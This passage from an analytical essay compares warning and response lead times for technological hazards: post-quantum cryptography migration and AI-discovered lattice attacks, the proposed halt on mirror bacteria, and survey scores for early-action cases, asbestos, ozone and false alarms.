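where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration to new codes will take, and *z* the years until the machine arrives.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, moving to new codes will take 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old codes is 15 years away. Ten plus eight is 18, so the hospital is three years late. Records it sends under the old codes in year 8 must stay secret until year 18, but a spy can read them from year 15. Records sent before year 5 are safe because they will no longer be sensitive by year 15.

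| Machine arrives in | Result for *x* = 10, *y* = 8 | Records exposed while still sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 7 years to spare | None |
| 18 years | Just in time | None |
| 15 years | 3 years late | Those sent in years 5 to 8 |
| 10 years | 8 years late | Everything sent from now to year 8 |
| 5 years | 13 years late | The same, and everything sent in the past 5 years |

Even if the hospital in the last row finished its migration tomorrow, the migration would not protect the records that somebody copied last year.

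The test adds the years of secrecy to the condition for a timely defence from the door-lock example. It assumes the new codes are finished, as they have been since 2024. In 2006, *y* would also have had to include 18 years of research and standard-setting.

Signatures are less urgent because nobody can use a future machine to forge today's login. Their *x* is zero, so the hospital has seven years to spare if the machine arrives in year 15. The exceptions are signatures in devices such as satellites and industrial controllers, whose makers may build in a key that nobody can replace for decades.

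Nobody knows *z*, but the test is still useful because *x* and *y* are much easier to estimate. An American agency that completes its migration in 2030 and handles data that must stay secret for ten years is safe if the machine arrives in 2040 or later. If the migration takes until 2035, the agency is safe only if the machine arrives in 2045 or later, and 2045 is beyond the range that GAO reported.

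### A smaller machine would be enough

Estimates of how many qubits a quantum computer would need to break RSA-2048 have fallen roughly a thousandfold since 2012, mostly because of better algorithms and error correction rather than better hardware. Real qubits make errors, so designers combine many noisy ones into a single reliable "logical" qubit. A typical estimate in 2012 was about a billion noisy qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced it to 20 million, and *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced it to under a million with the same assumptions about the hardware.

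Gidney did this mainly by accepting a longer computation in exchange for a smaller machine. The 2019 formulas give about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive kind of operation. The 2025 design needs only 1,399 logical qubits but 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, so it takes up to a week rather than eight hours. The delay would probably matter little to a spy decrypting old messages. In February 2026 Iceberg Quantum, an Australian start-up, published a design with fewer than 100,000 noisy qubits, using a more compact form of error correction.

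Longer RSA keys would not help much against quantum computers. By Gidney's figures, breaking a 4,096-bit key takes less than twice as many logical qubits as breaking a 2,048-bit key, and about six times as many gates.

### Deadlines and progress

Governments and companies have responded by shortening their deadlines. An executive order in 2026 moved the American federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). That October, NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan disallows quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

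| Deadline | Who | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Suppliers of new US national security systems | All new purchases |
| Mid-2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems |
| 2029 | Google | Its own systems |
| 2030 | US federal agencies | The exchange of encryption keys |
| 2031 | US federal agencies | Digital signatures |
| End of 2035 | Everyone who follows NIST's standards | All remaining use of the old codes |

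Adoption has been much faster in some places than the NSA's twenty years. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually in a hybrid. Browsers can change quickly because a few companies write nearly all of them and can update them overnight. Google's Chrome turned on a draft version of ML-KEM by default in April 2024, before the standard was final. Nobody can update a warship or a power station that quickly, and the NSA's latest advice includes identifying which equipment cannot be updated at all.

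### Attacks found with AI in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on module lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These arrange the secret numbers in regular blocks, which keeps the keys small but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several cryptographers, who published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

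The group gives the attack's running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

where *n* is the size of each block, *k* the number of blocks, and poly(*k*) an expression that grows with *k*. The exponent of the total cost therefore grows with the square of log *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises log₂ *n* from 8 to 9 and its square from 64 to 81, an increase of about a quarter. In an exponential attack, the exponent would double. Bigger blocks therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

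This does not break the standards, because they keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which make the attack much less effective. Even for the smallest version of ML-KEM, the group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, whereas Shor's algorithm needs only about 2³³ Toffoli gates to break RSA-2048. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on the lattice systems in common use, and none at all on lattices without the block pattern. The group mentions a separate attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers, but it is only slightly faster than exponential. That attack builds on another AI result, OpenAI's refutation of a famous conjecture about hard logic problems.

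The group expects the quantum attack to improve but cannot say whether it will ever matter in practice. It advises organisations to continue the migration, use the highest security level they can, and combine algorithms that rely on different mathematics. It also wants more standards that do not use lattices. NIST had already started on this, and in March 2025 it chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a back-up for ML-KEM.

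On 2 December the NSA called for the migration away from the old codes to be sped up immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies. Otto's report linked the warning to the lattice papers, but three days later Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two were unrelated. Researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. The companies have not published the details, but they say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the new standards. NIST (2026) also remains confident in those standards.

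Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Two people familiar with the research told the Financial Times that it did not break RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Both could be right if the research weakened the old codes without making an attack practical. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's AI agents had made old 1,024-bit RSA keys easier to attack but left 2,048-bit keys secure, according to Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026).

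For Mosca's test, this means that *z* is the time until anything breaks the old codes, whether or not it is a quantum computer. Believing that quantum computers were far off, or impossible, now looks like a much weaker reason to have put off the migration. The replacement that cryptographers had prepared against quantum computers was ready when AI produced a different danger. That was partly luck, since the AI models might have found the serious weakness in lattices instead.

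### What made the preparation easier

Post-quantum cryptography may be the best example of long-range technical preparation for a danger that had not arrived. Hundreds of people worked on it for about twenty years, and a large part of the internet now uses what they produced. They had several advantages that Drexler's circle lacked.

Shor had described the threat precisely, so a cryptographer designing a replacement knew which mathematics to avoid without having to know what the quantum computer would look like or who would build it. The Foresight drafters, by contrast, had to guess at the design of a machine before they could write rules for it.

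NIST also got years of feedback from expert attacks, largely for free, because cryptographers can build a reputation by breaking a rival's code. Nobody could build one by defeating a nanotechnology rule, because there was nothing to attack.

The work also had paying customers, because banks, governments and technology companies already bought encryption and replaced it from time to time. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems to the new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. That is a lot to spend on defending against a machine that nobody has built, but agencies could treat it as ordinary maintenance of their computer systems. The defence also didn't need the cooperation of the people building quantum computers. A bank and its customers can protect their own connection whatever anyone else does, whereas Szilard's secrecy plan failed when one laboratory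 in Paris refused to join.

Even with these advantages, the schedule is tight. Cryptographers did little organised work in the first twelve years after Shor's result. If they had started the competition in 2004 instead of 2016, the standards might have been ready by 2012. They might also have been worse, because Regev did not publish his scheme until 2005 and the most efficient lattice designs came later. But the delay has certainly done harm, because nobody can now protect messages that spies copied before the new codes were in use.

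## Calling for a halt a decade or more ahead: mirror life

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked the world not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. The 38 scientists judged that no defence against the bacteria would be good enough. Cryptographers, by contrast, could build a defence against quantum computers without asking anyone to stop work on the machines.

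### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of most of their main building blocks, making DNA from "right-handed" units and proteins from "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. On its own it would live much as an ordinary bacterium does, because all its parts would fit one another. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once. It will therefore exist only if somebody builds it.

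The danger would come from mirror life's contact with ordinary life. An immune cell detects a germ when receptors on the cell fit molecules on the germ, and nearly all of these receptors are handed. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh and one of the 38, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how Hand changed his mind after looking at the earlier stages of an infection. The cells that detect an invader and alert the rest of the immune system also rely on handed molecules, so the body might never start making the antibodies. Experiments give this some support, since mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria get through the skin and gut all the time and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might go on multiplying.

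Mirror bacteria might also do well outdoors. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. They would find less food than their rivals because many nutrients are handed too, but Adamala's group thinks there are enough symmetrical nutrients for them to grow. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

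### How the would-be builders changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University had warned in 1992, soon after another team made the first mirror protein, that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. They advised anyone planning to make such organisms to consider this first. Hardly anyone pursued the issue. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that twenty years ago the argument was almost purely theoretical.

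In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation then gave $4 million to a team that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European funders supported similar work. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who shared the American grant, told The New York Times (2024) that a mirror cell would be "a second tree of life". John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who also attended the meeting, recalls that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 were also short of this expertise.

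The same year, Open Philanthropy began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt explained his fears to Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. They failed, and explained why in a 299-page technical report. The 38 people who signed the *Science* article included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health.

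This was close to the red team that Ord thought the Manhattan Project should have had. Several of the biologists had wanted a mirror cell to be made before they found it dangerous, which makes their conclusion more believable. But the inquiry began with a funder that was looking for potential catastrophes, and that now helps to pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that members of the group set up to continue the work. Also, experts' failure to refute an argument is not a test of it. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said they did not have enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be", IFLScience reported.

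### What the 38 asked for

The group put the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. Its members have since spoken of 10 to 30 years, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* adds a cost of about half a billion dollars. They made four main requests:

- that nobody be allowed to do research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it
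- that nobody make a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins for such an organism
- that governments consider monitoring sales of certain mirror components
- that scientists study detection and defences openly, without building any mirror organism

Those calling for a halt on mirror life wanted no new limits on ordinary work with mirror molecules, some of which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

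Unlike the 1974 moratorium, this halt has no end date and would last until somebody produced compelling evidence of safety. The group also rejected using weakened bacteria, the compromise that had let biologists resume work in 1975. A mirror bacterium that depended on an artificial nutrient might still evolve or escape through human error. Someone could also deliberately remove the safeguard, or copy the method without it. Weakened *E. coli* did not raise this problem because ordinary *E. coli* already lived in everyone's gut.

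Defences such as mirror antibiotics might protect some people and crops, but nobody could spread them through every forest and ocean. According to the technical report, which Hanks quotes, releasing mirror viruses to kill the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the damage.

### From warning to binding rule

The anniversary summit at Asilomar produced a statement against creating mirror life. Scientists then debated the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, in Manchester that September, and at the US National Academies. Ireland and Ornes describe most of the positions that followed.

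| Who | Position | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommends a precautionary global moratorium | No |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, two private American funders | Will not fund work towards mirror organisms | On their own grants |
| UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder | Lists mirror biology among topics with a risk of misuse | No ban |
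| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026 | Wants international guardrails well before mirror life is possible | No |
| US government, July 2026 | Prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms | On federal grants |

The American rule is the strongest so far. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, mainly concerns experiments that make germs more dangerous, and it mentions mirror organisms only in two footnotes. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) said the policy would take effect in mid-November, though agencies have until January 2027 to write the terms into every grant.

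This rule came 34 years after the Purdue chemists' remark and 19 months after the article in *Science*. The remark seems the fairer starting point for measuring the response time, since the chemists had the central mechanism right and a biologist could have followed it up. Most of the 34 years passed before anyone studied the problem closely. Once a prominent group had done so, the rule came quickly, partly because the White House was already rewriting its policy on dangerous germs.

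The policy cannot stop companies that use their own money, and the government admits that doing so would take an act of Congress. No country had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once. He considers a ban on research that leads directly to mirror life "completely uncontroversial".

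### The case against a halt

Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. Glycans, the sugar chains that coat cells, exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even on germs, and the immune system can recognise both. This is a good reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would be completely invisible to the immune system, but it doesn't show that the body would respond strongly enough to survive. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror organisms are at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Even so, he wants more study, because too much is unknown to assess the risk.

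People who would have to enforce a rule are also unsure. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a live poll of 125 biosafety officers, scientists, policy analysts and others. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36 per cent said they did not know, 34 per cent said very or extremely risky, and nobody chose "not risky at all". Asked whether to prohibit research aimed at creating it, 42 per cent were unsure.

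Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, argues that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that a broad moratorium would be premature. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, also thinks mirror life is "probably quite some ways off", and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. George Church, another signer, sounds more worried. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. This may not contradict the other estimates, since finishing would take much longer than starting.

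The objection that mirror life is a decade or more away is weak against a ban on making the organism, because the ban wouldn't stop anything people can do now. It is much stronger against restrictions on work that is useful today, and most of the practical disagreement is about that work. Biologists argue most about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell's protein factory. Adamala would stop short of building one because she thinks it would bring a living mirror organism much closer. Zhu wants to develop one because it might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can, and he sees a fundamental gap between such a tool and a living thing. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

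If Zhu is right about the gap, biologists can safely build mirror ribosomes, and the ban need only cover mirror organisms. If Adamala is right, a rule that covers only organisms would apply too late, when companies already relied on most of the technology. The American policy names only mirror organisms, so it does not settle the matter. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Narrow lines are probably the best way to get agreement soon, but they still have to be drawn in the right place.

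### Why stopping is cheap now

The world loses very little by giving up mirror bacteria in the 2020s. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no research group is known to be trying to make them. No company sells a product that depends on them, so a ban would not hurt any workers or investors. Their most plausible use is to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, which chemists can make in other ways. The work would also be so expensive that a few large funders can block most of it by refusing to pay for it.

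An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that mirror bacteria would eventually save drug makers $10 billion, that an escape would kill a billion people, and that a government values each life at $1 million. The escape would cost 10¹⁵ dollars, so

break-even chance of disaster = 10¹⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 1 in 100,000

Making the bacteria would be worthwhile only if the chance were lower than that, and nobody can show that it is. The critics' uncertainty is therefore a weak argument against banning the bacteria. It is a stronger argument against banning mirror ribosomes, because that ban would give up more benefit and remove only part of the danger.

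Esvelt goes further, saying that a risk to the entire future of humanity isn't worth taking for any small fraction of the economy. Taken literally, this would forbid any experiment for which someone could imagine a path to extinction. The case against mirror bacteria is stronger than one based only on imagination, because it rests on a known property of molecules and the benefits are so small.

Stopping will get harder if the technology advances. Glass imagines a future drug company that promises to contain its mirror organisms and asks everyone to trust it. By then the company would have patients, shareholders and a factory. Collingridge's dilemma would normally make an early ban a guess, but biologists can foresee a good deal about mirror bacteria without knowing their design, since all of them would share the same reversed molecules. The technical report warned that if nobody raised serious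 concerns, well-meant research would probably lead to mirror life.

### What nobody can judge yet

Some of the feared effects can be tested safely. Fady's centre has run computer simulations which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It has also listed experiments, on matters such as immune recognition, that need only isolated mirror molecules. Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, which the 38 had also wanted researched. But a living bacterium might behave differently from its parts, a problem that also limited the mouse tests of bare virus DNA in the 1970s. A decisive test would require making a living mirror bacterium, which the group wants nobody to do.

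It is also too early to know whether the halt will last. So far it has mostly bound people who had already changed their minds. Nobody has yet had to turn down a profitable product or a military advantage, and a secret programme would be hard to find. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe found that many scientists and officials thought self-regulation might be enough until she took them through scenarios such as a new biological weapon. Many still tell her that it is too early to act, and she asks what signs would show that it was time.

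The warning has probably had some effect already, since biologists who once had public money to work towards a mirror cell have given up the goal. But they might never have reached it, so if there are still no mirror bacteria in 2050, it will be hard to tell whether restraint prevented them or they were too difficult to make.

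## How long the lead times ran, and what the cases can prove

Three of the six technologies in the table below have not arrived, so their lead times are still running and are counted only to the end of 2026.

| Technology | Warning lead time | Research lead time | Response time | Feedback | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 11 years, from 1934 | 3 years, from 1942 | 6 to 9 years | Little before the first test | The ignition calculation was right; secrecy may have slowed Germany slightly |
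| Recombinant DNA | 1 to 2 years, from 1971 | None; work began 1 to 2 years after arrival | 5 years | Yes, mostly after the rules were in place | The danger proved very small and the NIH relaxed its rules |
| Climate change | 10 or 30 years, from 1965 | 17 or 37 years, from 1958 | 25 to 40 years | Yes, every year | Good forecasts, late action |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 40 years and counting, from 1986 | 27 years and counting, from 1999 | No binding measure yet | Almost none | Nobody has built an assembler or needed the guidelines |
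| Quantum codebreaking | 32 years and counting, from 1994 | 20 years and counting, from 2006 | 28 years | Plenty | New codes are ready and partly in use |
| Mirror life | 34 years and counting, from 1992 | 7 years and counting, from 2019 | 34 years | Some, from isolated molecules | The US will not fund it, and nobody is known to be trying |

Several entries are debatable. The bomb's research lead time is counted from Teller's question about the atmosphere. It would be ten years if secrecy counted as safety work, because Szilard proposed secrecy to Lindemann in 1935. The bomb's response time also looks better than it should, because the first binding measure was official secrecy, which did nothing to make the weapon safer. Governments opened a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature only in 1968, 34 years after the patent.

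For climate change, the lead times depend on whether the harm is dated to the mid-1970s or to 1995, when its detection was announced. The research figures start with Keeling's measurements, which were basic science as much as safety work. The response time is 25 years if Finland's carbon tax counts and 40 years if only a treaty in force counts. For mirror life, the research figure starts when Open Philanthropy began to fund Esvelt. Starting with the larger group's inquiry would make it about two years.

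The three technologies that have not arrived all have warning lead times above thirty years, partly because the count keeps growing until the technology appears. Statisticians call such unfinished counts "censored". Each gives only a minimum, so they should not be averaged with the finished ones. Among the finished cases, only climate research began more than fifteen years ahead, and it dealt with a gas that people were already releasing. None of the six cases shows technical safety work that began fifteen years before a new invention and was then tested when the invention arrived.

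People took longer to act when they had more time. Biologists and the NIH took five years to make binding rules for experiments that were already possible, while the first binding rules on quantum codebreaking and mirror life took about thirty. Some of that delay was reasonable because the dangers were remote, but it was mostly neglect, since there was little organised work on either hazard in the early years.

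### Berger's criteria for a hard case

Grace's studies of Szilard and Asilomar drew on a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, about why preparations for AI looked unpromising to him. Grace took six criteria from it:

- People begin work fifteen years or more before they expect the event.
- The event is unlike earlier problems.
- Few eminent scientists are worried.
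- The prediction is complicated, for instance more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- The remedy is of little use if the danger never comes.
- The effort is a single attempt, with little feedback on whether it is working.

An effort that met all six and still succeeded would be good evidence that early work can succeed under bad conditions. Asilomar does not qualify, because it started late and had the support of eminent biologists. Three of its five organisers won Nobel Prizes, one of them later that year. The hazard was also only partly new, since people had long experience of invasive species. Post-quantum cryptography started early enough, but it does not qualify either, because Shor's proof made the prediction simple and cryptographers had plenty of feedback.

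The feedback criterion is less strict than it sounds, because people can sometimes measure something closely tied to a disaster without waiting for it to happen. Grace's example is an ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If scientists are confident that carbon dioxide determines the chance of the current stopping, they can judge their progress by measuring carbon dioxide, even if the current never slows.

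Szilard's secret patent comes closer. AI Impacts calls it a reasonably good example, partly because Szilard quite plausibly expected the bomb to be fifteen or more years away. In MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013), the researcher Jonah Sinick argues that anyone could see the destructive use of a large amount of concentrated energy, and that a Jewish refugee hardly needed foresight to keep it from the Nazis. He would have been more impressed if Szilard had filed the patent secretly when the Nazi regime was still years away. Sinick is right that the step from a chain reaction to a weapon was easy, but his argument doesn't address the hard part, which was taking the chain reaction seriously when Rutherford did not.

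The Foresight guidelines probably fit the criteria best of all, but nobody can tell whether they would have worked, because assemblers never arrived.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts turned these criteria into scores for its 2020 survey. Rick Korzekwa collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward for good suggestions. He rated each one from 0 to 10 on Berger's six criteria and on the severity of the threat, with high ratings for hard cases. Each total is a weighted average:

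score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of the weights

According to AI Impacts, years ahead had a weight of 20, lack of feedback 10, complexity 5 and novelty 3. Severity, scientists' lack of concern and narrowness of the solution each had a weight of 2. Korzekwa also scored Szilard and Asilomar for comparison.

| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Leo Szilard (comparison) | 7.24 |
| Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
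| Open Quantum Safe, a project to write quantum-resistant software | 6.80 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 |
| *The Population Bomb*, a book that predicted mass famine | 5.99 |
| Preparations for the year 2000 computer bug | 5.76 |
| Asilomar conference (comparison) | 5.70 |
| Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol | 3.74 |
| American fears of a missile gap with the Soviet Union | 3.22 |

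Korzekwa found no clear example of people tackling a severe and complex problem decades ahead without scientific support, similar experience or feedback.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. They add up to 44, so years ahead and feedback decide about two thirds of the score. Korzekwa converted the number of years into a rating of 2.75 for no notice, 7.1 for ten years and 9.6 for twenty. An action taken ten years ahead therefore gains

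(7.1 − 2.75) × 20 ÷ 44 ≈ 2.0 points

over one taken with no notice. That is more than the whole gap between Szilard and Asilomar. The gap between Szilard and antibiotic resistance is only 0.13 points, so changing a date by about a year could reverse their order.

The date for antibiotic resistance is wrong by much more than a year. AI Impacts puts Fleming's 1945 warning more than 20 years ahead of the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria, but doctors had found resistant staphylococci in hospital patients by 1942. The claim may refer to pneumococci, a common cause of pneumonia, in which resistance appeared in the 1960s. If Korzekwa entered twenty years and the right figure is zero, the score for Fleming's warning falls from 7.11 to about 4.0, and its rank falls from first to fifteenth among the 19 scored leads.

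The weights also affect the survey's main explanation. Korzekwa reports that the cases fell furthest short on years ahead and on feedback, each of which lowered the average score by 1.35 points. With equal weights, feedback would still have lowered it by 0.77 points, but years ahead by only 0.39, the smallest loss on any criterion. The shortage of cases without feedback is therefore the more robust finding.

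Korzekwa acknowledged that the scores were uncertain. His high estimate for a case was on average 80 per cent above his low one, so a case in the middle might range from about 4.0 to 7.2. More than half of the leads had a high estimate above Szilard's score. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because he assumed that his errors on different criteria were unrelated. Someone who misunderstands a case after half an hour's reading will probably misjudge several criteria at once. He could not find enough information to score the 2006 PQCrypto conference, which started organised work on perhaps the most successful defence in the table.

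The scores measure how closely an effort resembled a hard case, not whether it succeeded. *The Population Bomb* outranked Asilomar even though the book's predictions failed. Patterson came near the bottom because he was fighting a harm that had already begun, yet his work helped to get lead out of petrol. Because so few leads closely resembled a hard case, we cannot use the survey to estimate how often such efforts fail.

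All of the cases offered some feedback, though Korzekwa had expected some to offer almost none. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who built mountain fortresses against invasion, could watch other countries' wars. The cases had an average rating of 3.8 for lack of feedback, and none got more than 7.

### Late responses: asbestos and ozone

Long delays are easier to find than early action. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects fourteen hazards, including radiation and asbestos. Doctors reported radiation injuries as early as 1896. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, gave the first clear and credible warning about asbestos in 1898. Britain introduced its first binding rule on asbestos dust in 1931, 33 years later, and allowed some uses of white asbestos until a full ban in 1999, 101 years after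 her warning.

Deane was describing harm to people already at work, not forecasting it, so Britain had evidence that people studying assemblers or mirror bacteria could not have. The Agency offers a plausible reason for such delays. Prevention soon imposes obvious costs on particular firms, while the harm from doing nothing is less clear, comes later and falls on many people.

Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. The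 warning lead time was eleven years if arrival means the discovery of the hole. The response time was four years to the American ban and thirteen to the treaty.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) overstates the influence of the ozone hole's discovery by listing both the Montreal Protocol and the earlier Vienna Convention as results of it. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the discovery appeared in *Nature*. When they signed the Montreal Protocol, aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the hole to CFCs. The hole surely made the negotiators more anxious, but they acted without proof of its cause. They also had an easier task than climate negotiators, because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes.

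A shocking event can also change policy on a largely unrelated hazard. AI Impacts says that opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in Europe after mad cow disease, which spread through ordinary cattle feed. How quickly people respond to a warning can therefore depend on unrelated events in the news as well as on the quality of the warning.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Most of the cases in *Late lessons* are what the European Environment Agency calls "false negatives", hazards that people had early warning of and did nothing to prevent. Each case study had to identify the first plausible warning, according to slides from the Collaborative for Health and Environment (2013). Choosing cases this way makes warnings look more reliable than they are, because anyone who looks backwards from a proven hazard will find someone who was right about it. A fair test would also include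 warnings about things that turned out to be safe.

The editors of the first volume asked industry for examples of needless precaution and got none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, did their own search for cases that critics had described as over-regulation or health scares, interviewed experts, and ended up with 88. An earlier version of the study, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, appeared in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

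A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. The evidence came first from international scientific panels, then from national agencies, and from journal articles if neither had reviewed the question.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
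| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine cases were a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; American reluctance to approve irradiated food; and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

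The swine flu vaccination programme did the most harm. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme that December, and the pandemic never came. The vaccine seemed to have raised the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, from less than one in a million to between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000. At that rate, 40 million vaccinations would lead to 200 to 400 cases.

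Ford's decision was not obviously foolish. Including lawsuits, the programme cost roughly $225 million, while the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion and 70,000 lives. On money alone,

break-even chance of a pandemic = 225 million ÷ 7 billion ≈ 3 per cent

if the vaccine would have prevented all the losses, or about 6 per cent if it would have prevented half. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials feared that distributing it would then take too long, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. Hansen and Tickner also fault the government for paying too little attention to dissent. British researchers had deliberately infected six volunteers, and only four had developed even minor symptoms.

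The study concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but its 88 cases are accusations by critics, most of them from a handful of publications, rather than a sample of regulations. The figure of four out of 88 is therefore better evidence of how well critics choose their examples than of how often precautions prove unnecessary.

The result also depends on where the burden of proof lies. It is difficult to show that something is harmless, and at the time of the study the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If we count only the real risks and the genuine false alarms, 4 of 32 cases were false alarms, or one in eight. If all 32 of the disputed cases involved regulation and proved harmless, the share would be 36 of 64, more than half.

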